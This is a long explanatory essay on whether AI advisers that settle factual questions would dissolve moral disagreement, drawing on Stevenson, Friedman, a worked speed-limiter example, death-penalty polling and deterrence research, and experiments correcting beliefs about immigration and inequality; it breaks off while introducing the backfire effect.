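# Whether capable AI advisers would dissolve moral disagreement by settling its factual parts

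## What it would mean to settle the facts in a moral dispute

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right or wrong, or about what people ought to do. Common examples are disputes over capital punishment, abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. These disputes usually mix moral questions with factual ones. People who argue over the death penalty may disagree about whether it is ever right for the state to execute a murderer, and many also disagree about whether executions deter murder. Evidence could in principle settle the question of deterrence, because it is a question of cause and effect. Some moral disagreement might therefore disappear if people had better information, and a capable AI system could be a very good source of that information.

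Suppose two people, Ruth and Daniel, both sincerely want to act ethically but disagree about a policy. Each has a capable AI adviser, and the advisers agree on every fact that bears on the policy, including what would happen with and without it. How much of Ruth and Daniel's disagreement would disappear? Ruth and Daniel are principals, the people or groups an AI system advises or acts for. An AI adviser informs a principal's decisions but leaves the choice of values to the principal.

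Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, described software of roughly this kind. It would gather information, process it by moral criteria that the user supplies, and recommend the option that best meets them. If someone who cares about animals asked for a restaurant, it might recommend one that serves no factory-farmed meat. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". For a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total well-being they produce, the software would consider only expected utility. For other users, it would weigh expected utility against other criteria, such as religious ones. Two advisers with different users could therefore calculate the same expected utilities and still recommend opposite things. Giubilini and Savulescu also expected advisers with different users to collect different facts, since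 a user's values determine which facts are relevant. Ruth and Daniel's case is simpler because their advisers both have all the facts.

A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, was or will be, including what causes what. A person's values are what they count as good, bad, required or forbidden, and how much weight they give each. Since David Hume, most philosophers have accepted that factual beliefs can't establish what to do without at least one value. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because words like "cruel" and "courageous" both describe and judge. Hilary Putnam, among others, argued that it is less absolute than Hume supposed. For most purposes, the advisers can avoid such words. They can report how long a prisoner spends in isolation and what isolation does to his mind, and leave Ruth and Daniel to decide whether to call it cruel.

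### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson (1908–1979) built his theory of ethics on this division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, like a couple who place their wedding anniversary in different months. They disagree in attitude when they have desires, plans or intentions that cannot all be satisfied, as when one wants to dine where there is music and the other wants a quiet restaurant. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Since they already agree about the risk, no adviser could settle their dispute by telling them more about it.

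Most moral disputes mix disagreement in attitude with disagreement about facts. Stevenson's typical case is a wage negotiation. The union wants higher wages and the company opposes them, which is a disagreement in attitude, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. If they agreed on all of that but still had different aims, Stevenson wrote, they would "still have an ethical issue that is unresolved". If the company came to support the raise, however, the dispute would be over, even if its accountants never accepted the union's figures. An Oxford University Press summary of Stevenson's argument adds that attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant to the conflict.

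Stevenson went further and held that a moral judgment consists at least partly of an attitude. Moral realists reject this. They think moral convictions are beliefs about objective moral truths, so if Ruth thinks eating meat is wrong and Daniel denies it, one of them is mistaken, much as someone can be mistaken about the age of the Earth. The question about AI advisers doesn't depend on who is right, because the advisers supply only the non-moral facts. Both camps can accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, that moral disputes often arise from conflicting non-moral beliefs.

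The economist Friedman (1966) made the boldest claim for the importance of those roots. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, he judged that disinterested citizens in the West differ over economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. The progress of economics could in principle remove such differences, unlike differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight". His example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise the pay of the poor without putting many of them out of work, and opponents predict that it will eliminate enough jobs to increase poverty. Friedman allowed that two people could agree about a law's consequences and still disagree about the law, and he called his own judgment an empirical one, which evidence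 might overturn. He supported it with examples but did not count how many disputes fit it. His claim is also limited to economic policy and leaves out everyone with a stake in the outcome.

### Three conditions

The advisers can dissolve Ruth and Daniel's dispute only if the advisers agree with each other, Ruth and Daniel believe them, and Ruth and Daniel's verdicts depend on the facts in question. Stevenson made most of this point in 1944, when he wrote that the effect of a reason depends on "whether the hearer believes it" and on whether it then influences the hearer's attitudes.

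Agreement between advisers is easier to assume in a thought experiment than to get in practice, because the facts that matter most to policy are often forecasts and causal claims, for which the evidence is thin. Friedman complained that economists can seldom run controlled experiments and must interpret whatever evidence events happen to produce. He thought the evidence linking the quantity of money to rising prices was about as dramatic as evidence gets, yet with every new inflation some people denied that money had caused it.

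People may not believe a factual claim even when the evidence for it is good. Friedman thought laymen and experts alike are tempted to reject factual conclusions whose moral implications they dislike. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means forming or defending factual beliefs because they suit one's existing wants or values. People may also disagree about whom to trust. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in counting disputes about evidence, expertise and trustworthy knowledge among the features of the most divisive moral issues. If Daniel thinks that Ruth's side built both advisers, their agreement will not persuade him.

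The requirement John and his mother fail is that their verdicts depend on the facts. Anyone who opposes executions whatever their effect on the murder rate fails it too.

Two advisers who gave the same mistaken figure could end a dispute as effectively as two who gave the right one, provided the people they advised believed them. Agreement on a mistaken figure would not settle the facts, so the factual part of a disagreement needs a stricter definition. It is the part that would disappear if both sides held the same *true* factual beliefs and judged by their present values.

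### A worked example

Suppose the policy is a law that would put a speed limiter in every car. Ruth and Daniel each score it by taking the number of deaths they expect it to prevent in a year and subtracting the number of deaths they consider as bad as the lost liberty. They support the law if the score is positive. Someone who considers the lost liberty as bad as 60 deaths would support the law if they expected it to prevent more than 60 deaths a year and oppose it if they expected fewer. The expected number of deaths prevented is a factual belief, and the weight given to the lost liberty is a value. In all three cases below, the law would actually prevent 80 deaths a year, and the advisers report that number.

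| | Liberty cost (Ruth / Daniel) | Deaths each expects to prevent | Scores before advice | Scores at the true figure of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 / 60 | 100 / 20 | +40 / −40 | +20 / +20 |
| Case 2 | 30 / 90 | 100 / 20 | +70 / −70 | +50 / −10 |
| Case 3 | 30 / 90 | 50 / 120 | +20 / +30 | +50 / −10 |

In case 1 Ruth and Daniel have the same values, and the whole dispute comes from their beliefs. Ruth was too optimistic about the limiters and Daniel far too pessimistic. Once both accept the figure of 80, they give the law identical scores and both support it. Friedman saw the dispute over the minimum wage in the same way.

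In case 2 the beliefs are the same as before, but Daniel now values the liberty three times as highly as Ruth does. The gap between their scores starts at 140, of which 80 comes from their beliefs (100 against 20) and 60 from their values (90 against 30). The advisers remove the 80 and cannot change the 60. Ruth and Daniel end up much closer but still vote on opposite sides.

Ruth and Daniel could have ended up agreeing about the law. The gap in case 2 shrinks to 60 whatever the true figure is, but they split over the limiters only if that figure is between 30 and 90. Below 30 both oppose the limiters, and above 90 both support them. Had the figure been 95, their scores would have been +65 and +5, and the dispute over the law would have ended. A survey of how they would vote would then have shown agreement, while a survey of how much they value the freedom to drive fast would have shown them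 as far apart as before. So how much disagreement remains between the same two people can depend on whether one compares their verdicts or their values.

In Case 3, Ruth and Daniel both support the law at the outset, and their scores are only 10 apart. Daniel values liberty highly, but he expects the law to prevent 120 deaths, which is enough to outweigh the loss of liberty. When the advisers report that it would prevent only 80, Ruth supports the law more strongly and Daniel turns against it. Their factual errors had hidden the difference in their values. Settling the facts can therefore create a dispute as well as end or narrow one.

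Economists have known for decades about agreements like this, which challenge the idea that society should always adopt what everyone prefers. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. A man whose chance of winning is p expects p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, which is positive only if p is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Both men want to fight only because each is at least 85% sure he will win, and they cannot both be right. If an adviser told them the odds were even, each would expect −2 and they would agree not to fight. If the adviser instead gave one of them a 90% chance, that man would still want the duel and his opponent would not.

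*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) named this phenomenon and gave a political example. Everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The others love that way of life and expect only a little traffic and a little more convenience. Mongin held that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. He also showed that, in the standard theory of rational choice, whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they would agree for opposite reasons. Because this result is about possible choices, it does not show how many real laws have supporters of this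 kind, but it does make case 3 hard to dismiss as a product of the particular numbers used.

The arithmetic makes the advisers look more useful than they would be, in two ways. It assumes that Ruth and Daniel weigh lives and liberty in a common unit, which some people would refuse to do. If Daniel thought the state had no business controlling his car however many lives that saved, he would in effect give his liberty infinite weight, and no report about deaths could change his mind. The example also has the advisers report a single true number, whereas a real adviser would give a forecast with a range. Two people who accept the same range can still disagree about how much risk to take for the better outcomes, and that is also a disagreement about values.

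### What counts as radical

The 60 points that survive in case 2 are remaining disagreement, which may or may not be radical. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even if all parties were fully informed, unbiased and had reasoned well. Daniel might put liberty at 90 because he has thought hard about it, or because he has a long commute and likes to drive fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relevant conditions as the most favourable that human inquirers could hope to achieve, and lists self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection among the things that can keep people from reaching them. An adviser who only supplies facts leaves all of these in place. Remaining disagreement is therefore the wider category, since some of it might yield to better reasoning after the facts were settled. Philosophers dispute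 how much of it, if any, is radical, and predictions about what superintelligent advisers could achieve depend heavily on the answer. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues use "radical moral disagreement" more loosely, for disputes that are intense, polarised and resistant to dialogue, and such disputes can still rest on a factual mistake.

Shearer (2025), in *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 US adults from March 2025. Eight in ten said that on important issues the two parties' voters disagree about basic facts as well as about plans and policies, while 18% said that these voters can agree on the facts. Democrats (83%) and Republicans (79%) gave nearly the same answer, as did respondents to a similar question in 2016 (81%). These are impressions of other voters, and people may well exaggerate how far apart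 the parties are. Among those who saw no agreement on basic facts, 53% said a major reason is that the two sides get different information, and 67% said a major reason is that they interpret the same information differently. Advisers that gave both sides the same information would fix the first problem but would not by themselves change the second.

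## The death penalty and whether it deters murder

Philosophers often use the death penalty as an example of a moral dispute that rests on a fact. If the two sides differ only over whether executions deter murder, a good enough study would settle the dispute. Some people say their views depend on deterrence in this way. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) reports a June 1991 Gallup poll in which 76% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder. When Gallup asked those supporters to suppose that new evidence showed it did not lower the murder rate, support fell to 52%. A similar question in 1986 had cut support from 70% to 51%.

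The drop in 1991 amounts to 32% of supporters, and the drop in 1986 to 27%. The share must have been higher among supporters who believed that the death penalty deterred murder, because those who already doubted it had no reason to change their answer. Only 51% of the whole 1991 sample held that belief, according to Gallup. If everyone who changed their answer had held it, then at least 24 out of every 51 supporters who believed in deterrence, or nearly half, said they would stop supporting executions if there were no deterrent effect.

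This would not have brought Americans closer together. With 76% in favour and 18% opposed, two people picked at random had about a 27% chance of being on opposite sides. If everyone who gave up their support had joined the opponents, the split would have been 52 to 42 and the chance would have risen to 44%. Some of the majority had agreed only because they shared a belief in deterrence, much as Daniel agreed with Ruth only because he overestimated the speed limiters. Evidence that executions do deter murder might have reduced disagreement by winning over some opponents.

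A hypothetical question measures what people think their opinion depends on, and they may be wrong about that. Gallup showed respondents no evidence, so they did not have to decide whether to trust a study or look for a flaw in it. The question also makes dropping support for the death penalty look more reasonable than keeping it, since it is awkward to insist on a policy just after supposing that it fails. The answers are therefore better evidence about the people who kept their position. About two-thirds of supporters said they would still want the death penalty even if it deterred nobody.

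### The reasons people give

In the same 1991 poll, Gallup asked supporters to explain their view in their own words. Half gave some version of "an eye for an eye", and 13% mentioned deterrence. Gallup's *Understanding Americans' Support for the Death Penalty* (2003) reports that 37% of supporters gave the eye-for-an-eye answer and another 13% said that murderers deserve to die. Only 11% mentioned deterrence, the same share as mentioned saving taxpayers' money. Among opponents, 46% said it is wrong to take a life, and only 4% said that executions do not deter.

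In 1991, 13% of supporters named deterrence as a reason, but 32% said they would change their minds if the death penalty did not deter murder. The hypothetical question may have exaggerated the importance of deterrence, but a reason can also be decisive without being the first to come to mind. Someone may believe that murderers deserve death, worry about executing an innocent person, and accept that risk only because she thinks executions save lives. If asked for her reason, she would talk about what murderers deserve, but she might still change sides if she stopped believing in deterrence.

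Other factual beliefs matter too. A quarter of opponents in 2003 mentioned wrongful convictions, up from 11% in 1991, and Gallup suggested that news of death row prisoners cleared by DNA evidence might be the cause. Radelet and Akers noted that many people wrongly expect a murderer who escapes execution to be free after a short sentence. When Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative in 1991, support for the death penalty fell to 53%, almost the same drop as when Gallup asked people to suppose that it did not deter murder. The question about life imprisonment changed the policy options as well as the facts, so it does not isolate the effect of the mistaken belief about sentences. Still, the result suggests that an adviser who discussed only deterrence would miss much of what people want to know.

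### Support after belief in deterrence fell

Most Americans have since stopped believing that the death penalty deters murder, which is close to the situation Gallup had asked them to imagine. Gallup polled them on both deterrence and support for the death penalty during this change.

| Gallup poll | Say it deters murder | Favour the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 62% | 72% |
| June 1991 | 51% | 76% |
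| May 2006 | 34% | 65% |
| October 2011 | 32% | 61% |

Gross (1998), in *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, saw no obvious relationship between support for the death penalty and belief that it deters murder. Support had risen in the 1970s and early 1980s while belief in deterrence stayed at about 60%, then held steady in the 1990s while the belief declined. The longer record fits the philosophers' example better. From 1991 to 2011, belief in deterrence fell by 19 points. If nearly half of the people who lost the belief had also dropped their support, as the 1991 answers suggest, support would have fallen by about 9 points, but it fell by 15. Worry about wrongful convictions probably explains some of the drop, though national trends cannot separate the causes.

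The levels are more informative than the trend. In 2011, 61% favoured the death penalty and 32% thought it deterred murder. Even if everyone who believed in deterrence supported the death penalty, nearly half of its supporters did not think it deterred murder. Gallup's *Americans Hold Firm to Support for Death Penalty* (2008) had reported the same pattern and attributed it to people's concept of justice.

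Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reported in November that 49% of Americans favour the death penalty for murder, the first Gallup figure below 50% since 1971. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, put opposition at 45% and noted that Gallup interviewed its 1,200 adults after Tennessee had tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. The three-point drop in support from a year earlier could be due to chance in a sample of that size, but the fall from 80% in 1994 is too large to be.

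Four months earlier, the Pew Research Center had found much higher support. In its July survey of 3,554 adults, 66% were in favour and 32% opposed (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). Much of the difference is probably because Pew uses an online panel and Gallup telephones people. When Pew tried both methods at the same times in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Pew's survey is still more useful here because Pew also asked about deterrence and morality. Overall, 59% said the death penalty does not deter serious crime, while 68% called it morally justified for a crime like murder. Oliphant and Cerda's *Appendix* (2026) compares supporters with opponents.

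| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters serious crime | 50% | 17% |
| It is morally justified for a crime like murder | 90% | 26% |
| Black and white people are equally likely to get it for similar crimes | 60% | 24% |
| Safeguards ensure that no innocent person will be put to death | 32% | 11% |

Half of the death penalty's supporters do not say that it deters, and 17% of its opponents say that it does. These two groups make up about 38% of American adults, and their positions are the opposite of what one would expect if people decided on deterrence alone. Supporters and opponents are far more sharply divided over whether the death penalty is morally justified, although that is partly because calling a punishment justified is close to saying that one favours it. The two sides also agree on some factual questions. Only a third of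 supporters think the safeguards against executing an innocent person are adequate, so most of them accept a risk that opponents often give as a reason for abolition. The widest gap between the political parties, however, is over the factual question of whether Black and white people are equally likely to be sentenced to death for similar crimes. 77% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats say that they are.

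An older survey suggests that people may take a position on the death penalty first and find reasons for it later. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, questioned 500 people in northern California, of whom 59% supported the death penalty and 31% opposed it. Most knew little about the relevant facts and said that being wrong about deterrence would not affect their attitude. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. For example, 82% of supporters but only 3% of opponents agreed that the country needs capital punishment to show criminals it is serious about crime. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people do not reason their way to a view on the death penalty, and that the view may be an emotional expression of their ideological self-image.

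Half of today's supporters no longer claim that executions deter, even though the claim would help their side, so the previous explanation is incomplete. They seem to have accepted an inconvenient fact and kept their verdict. This suggests that they are less stubborn about facts than Ellsworth and Ross's respondents were, and that many of them do not need deterrence to justify their support.

### What researchers know about deterrence

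An adviser could not simply look up whether the death penalty deters murder, because researchers have disputed the evidence. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight murders. Robert Bork, then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, used the estimate to defend the death penalty. A panel appointed by the National Academy of Sciences strongly criticised Ehrlich's methods, and most other researchers found that executions had about the same effect on murder as long prison terms. Ehrlich's student Stephen Layson later raised the estimate to about 18 murders per execution, and critics attacked that estimate too.

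Radelet and Akers surveyed the 70 living presidents and past presidents of three American scholarly associations for criminology and law, asking them to answer from the research rather than from their personal opinions. Sixty-seven replied, and about 84% of them said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate, compared with 41% of the public in 1991. However, few of these eminent criminologists had studied capital punishment themselves.

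In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the studies of the previous three decades and concluded that they do not show whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect on it. The committee advised policymakers not to rely on these studies. Most of the criminologists thought executions have no deterrent effect, whereas the committee thought nobody had measured the effect well enough to say.

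Executions are so rare that any deterrent effect is hard to detect. Suppose a state has about 1,200 murders a year, the number rises or falls by 100 for unrelated reasons, and the state executes four people. If Ehrlich was right, those executions prevent 32 murders, too few to stand out from the ordinary changes. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers made this point about the real figures in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (2005). They also showed that modest changes to the statistical methods could turn an estimate of lives saved into an estimate of lives lost. They noted that murder rates in Canada, which last executed anyone in 1962, had risen and fallen closely with those in the United States.

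Another difficulty is that the effect of executing murderers depends on the punishment they would otherwise receive. The National Research Council committee complained that studies usually ignored how severe that alternative was. It also complained that researchers had to guess what potential murderers believe about their chances of execution, which matters because a risk can deter only people who know about it.

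A better adviser would therefore have to estimate how many murders a particular state would have with executions and how many with a specified alternative, such as life without parole. No state can try both at once, and nobody is going to randomly assign the death penalty to states. A very capable AI system might design better studies or find useful evidence in court and police records, but more intelligence would not by itself supply the missing experiment. An honest estimate of the difference in murders might still be a range that includes zero.

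Ruth and Daniel would then have to decide which mistake to risk. The American scholar Ernest van den Haag argued in 1969 that, when the evidence is uncertain, it is better to risk executing murderers without deterring anyone than to risk the lives of victims whom executions might have saved. Someone who thinks the state needs a very strong reason to kill would draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty.

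### When the moral view comes first

People also reason from the verdict to the facts. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need to feel that a neutral observer would find their conclusion reasonable. So they search their memories for supporting evidence and examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. The result feels like an honest assessment, which makes motivated reasoning hard to notice in oneself.

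For the best-known demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students, the before-and-after study indicated that executions deter murder and the other study indicated that they do not. For the rest, the results were reversed. Students on each side judged the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

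If people usually responded to evidence this way, a well-informed adviser might make disputes worse, but later work gives good reason to doubt that they do. Lord and his colleagues had asked the students how much their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring the attitudes before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, they again found that people judged the studies in a biased way, but direct measures of attitude did not show the two sides moving apart. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, reported three larger experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found no sign that people moved away from the evidence they read.

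It is also debatable whether the students were unreasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist should doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine. Lord and his colleagues accepted this, but they objected to the students then using their slanted reading of the studies as further support for the belief that had slanted it.

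In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested more directly whether a moral view can create a factual belief. They first found that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This held for invented dilemmas and for real issues, including capital punishment. But people's factual beliefs could have shaped their moral views, so Liu and Ditto then gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays didn't discuss its benefits or harms, but they changed what readers believed about both. Their explanation is that people dislike having to choose between doing what is right and getting good results, and avoid the choice by believing that the two go together.

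In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) found a smaller and more complicated effect on other issues. In January 2020 they surveyed 1,863 Americans on six topics: migration, eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. One group of 375 only judged how likely factual statements were to be true, such as that animals feel less pain than humans. Another group of 385 said how much they agreed with a moral statement on each topic, such as that it is wrong to eat animals, before judging the factual statements. Neither group received new information.

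Thinking about values first made no significant difference to the overall pattern of factual beliefs, and the effect was no greater on the topics where people's values differed most. But the gap between the beliefs of the left and the right did widen, from 0.27 points in the first group to 0.47 in the second, an increase of about three-quarters. Both gaps are small on a scale that runs from one to five. Barron and colleagues predicted the widening in a plan they registered in advance, but the plan did not include the regression that revealed it, so the result deserves less confidence than a fully planned test. A chance to keep money by giving less to a related charity did not shift people's beliefs. Barron and colleagues chose statements on which scientists had no clear consensus because they expected motivated reasoning to be strongest there. If they were right, an adviser who could settle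 such questions would leave less room for motivated reasoning.

### What correcting the belief would achieve

Suppose that Daniel finds executions abhorrent and believes, partly for that reason, that they deter nobody. If his adviser told him that they do deter, he might distrust the adviser. He might also accept the correction and still oppose executions, because his opposition never depended on that belief. Ruth, who supports executions, could likewise stop believing that they deter murder and still think that murderers deserve to die. A survey taken after the advice would show more agreement about the facts but almost as much disagreement about the death penalty. Many American supporters already seem to doubt deterrence and favor executions anyway.

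Even so, the adviser would have made it harder for either side to avoid defending its moral view. While the evidence is unclear, a supporter who mainly wants retribution can argue from the lives that executions save, which sounds less vengeful, and an opponent can avoid saying that he would let innocent people die rather than allow the state to kill. Radelet and Akers complained that politicians who never read the research can pick whichever studies support them, because every finding has a published criticism. If Ruth and Daniel trusted the same answer, they might still disagree, but they would be arguing about what actually divides them, with Ruth having to defend retribution and Daniel an absolute limit on what the state may do.

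If Liu and Ditto are right, Daniel's belief that executions save nobody may also spare him a hard choice, which the adviser would force him to make. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if each execution prevents many murders, a government that refuses to execute is choosing to let more people die, and may be obliged to use the death penalty. Carol Steiker replied that it has no such obligation even if executions do deter, because killing someone is a different kind of wrong from failing to prevent a murder. So even in philosophers' standard example of a dispute about a fact, granting the fact leads to an old dispute about values.

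Researchers have tested how many people change their minds when their factual beliefs are corrected, but more thoroughly on immigration and inequality than on the death penalty. Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted in 1972 that Americans who knew the facts about the death penalty would reject it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 by giving people in Massachusetts essays about capital punishment to read. Support fell among those who read about its effects, including the evidence on deterrence, but people who strongly favoured retribution were the least likely to change their minds.

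## Correcting beliefs about immigration and inequality

In *Factual Belief Polarization Between Democrats and Republicans*, Rekker (2024) tested whether Democrats and Republicans are further apart on the facts or on their ideals. In January 2022 he surveyed 2,253 Americans online about income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending. On each issue he asked for a factual belief (for example, what share of the federal budget goes to defence), an ideal (what share should go to defence) and a policy attitude (whether the country should spend more or less). He measured beliefs and ideals in the same units so that he could compare the two gaps directly. For climate change, he asked how likely it is that humans are the main cause (the belief) and how certain we would have to be of this to justify extensive spending and regulation (the ideal).

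Rekker then randomly assigned the 2,054 people who had passed a short arithmetic test to three groups. One group received the true figures before stating their ideals and policy attitudes, and a control group received no figures.

| Issue | Figure that people received | Where the parties differed more | Did ideals move closer? | Did policy attitudes move closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income differences | The richest tenth of households have 18 times the after-tax income of the poorest tenth | About equal | Yes | No |
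| Defence spending | 11% of the federal budget | About equal | Yes | No |
| Climate change | Scientists are more than 99% sure that humans are the main cause | Beliefs | No | No |
| Immigration | Immigrants and their children are 26% of the population | Ideals | No | No |

On three of the four issues, then, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the facts at least as much as about their ideals, which suggests that an adviser could correct a lot. But learning the true figures did not bring the parties' policy attitudes closer on any issue. On immigration there was little to correct, because both parties' estimates were already fairly accurate. There was much more to correct on climate change. The median Republican thought that about 75% certainty would justify action, but Republicans who learned that scientists are more than 99% sure did not become more willing to act, and many of them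 raised the level of certainty they required.

Even the change in people's ideal percentages may mean less than it seems to. When people say how much the country should spend on defence, they tend to start from what they think it spends now. After learning that the true share was 11%, Democrats typically named a slightly lower ideal and most Republicans a somewhat higher one. Their ideals were closer because both sides had started from the same number, but Democrats still wanted to cut spending and Republicans still wanted to raise it. An ideal percentage is therefore a poor measure of someone's values, since it depends partly on what they believe about current spending.

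Other experiments on inequality have had mixed results. In one that Rekker reviewed, Californian Republicans became more favourable to a progressive income tax after learning how unequal incomes in their state were, which brought them closer to Democrats. In another, Americans changed their idea of a fair income distribution but not their views on redistribution. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), found that information about inequality greatly changed how people saw the problem but hardly changed what they wanted the government to do about it. Support for the estate tax, which the United States levies on the property of people who die, was an exception. It doubled when people learned how few estates pay the tax.

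### What happens on immigration

Researchers who correct beliefs about immigration have most often corrected the number of immigrants. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reported seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. In an earlier study, Americans had guessed on average that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. Sides explained on the politics site Good Authority that the true figure changed people's estimates. In one experiment, people who read it lowered their estimates by six percentage points, and people who were explicitly corrected after guessing lowered theirs by 11. But the correct information did not consistently change people's views on immigration.

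In a 2016 version of the paper, Hopkins and colleagues reported the first four experiments separately. They asked people how many immigrants the country should admit, on a scale from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). In 2006, people who received a correction averaged 3.74 and people who only guessed averaged 3.51, so the correction seemed to increase hostility to immigration. In 2008, people who read the true figure averaged 3.53 and people who only guessed averaged 3.83, so the information seemed to reduce hostility. Two more surveys in 2010, with 1,863 respondents in total, showed a combined difference of 0.10 in the hostile direction, which could easily be chance. The correction also had no larger effect on the people who had overestimated the number most.

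Broader information does somewhat better. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal asked 1,193 Americans to estimate the number of immigrants and how many were undocumented, unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. On average, people guessed that about 24% were unemployed, when the official figure was about 6%. Half of the sample then saw the correct answers, which improved their beliefs about immigrants by 0.28 standard deviations, a shift that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. On an index of five policy questions, the shift was only 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

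Grigorieff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 802 people and again found almost no immediate effect on the policy index. Four weeks later they found a statistically significant effect of 0.12. Most of the effects came from Republicans and others who started with more negative views, so the information probably brought the parties slightly closer together.

*Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration* (Haaland and Roth, 2019) focused on one factual question that matters to many opponents of immigration. In an earlier American survey, 57% of opponents but only 23% of supporters agreed that immigrants take jobs from Americans. Haaland and Roth showed some of their 3,130 respondents research that found no harm to wages or employment from the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when a sudden influx of Cubans increased Miami's low-skilled workforce by 20%. Support for low-skilled immigration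 rose by 0.14 standard deviations, or a quarter of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The effect lasted into a follow-up survey, which they disguised by asking about other topics first, so people were probably not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The comparison with the party gap shows how large the effect was, but not how much of the gap it closed. If both parties had moved by the same amount, the gap would have stayed the same. Economists also disagree about what happened in Miami. George Borjas reanalysed the data in 2017 and concluded that the wages of the least educated men had fallen sharply. Critics replied that the apparent fall came from a change in who had been surveyed. An honest adviser would have to mention this dispute, and might persuade fewer people than Haaland and Roth did.

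### Accepting the figure and moving the standard

In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Hogue Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2024) studied how people respond to a correction they accept. They asked 962 Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, and what share should be allowed to. They told everyone that 8.6% of white Americans received them, and also told a random group the true figure for Mexican immigrants, about 15%. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates but did not become significantly more likely to support higher immigration or more money for food stamps.

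Among the people who had overestimated the most, those who saw the correction said that about 34% of Mexican immigrants should be allowed food stamps, compared with about 43% among those who did not see it. Hogue Rovelo and colleagues concluded that these people had lowered the level of welfare use they considered acceptable so that they could keep their view of immigration. However, the researchers had not planned to analyse this group separately, and they found no significant shift among everyone who had guessed too high. In a 2026 version of the paper, they still describe the evidence as suggestive.

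There is also a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks 40% of Mexican immigrants receive food stamps may assume that about that many need them, and on learning that the true share is 15%, she could reasonably conclude that fewer need help. And since 34% is more than twice the true share, the average person in this group had not set a standard that Mexican immigrants failed to meet.

In *Correcting Citizens' Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants*, Jørgensen and Osmundsen (2020) gave a nationally representative sample of Danes the true figures on immigrants' numbers, crime or dependence on welfare. Similarly, the Danes updated their factual beliefs, but they interpreted the new figures selectively and did not change their policy preferences.

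### The backfire effect

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief can strengthen it, which they called a backfire effect. In five experiments, they gave undergraduates mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim on a subject such as the war in Iraq. Some of the articles also included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among students whose politics already inclined them towards it.

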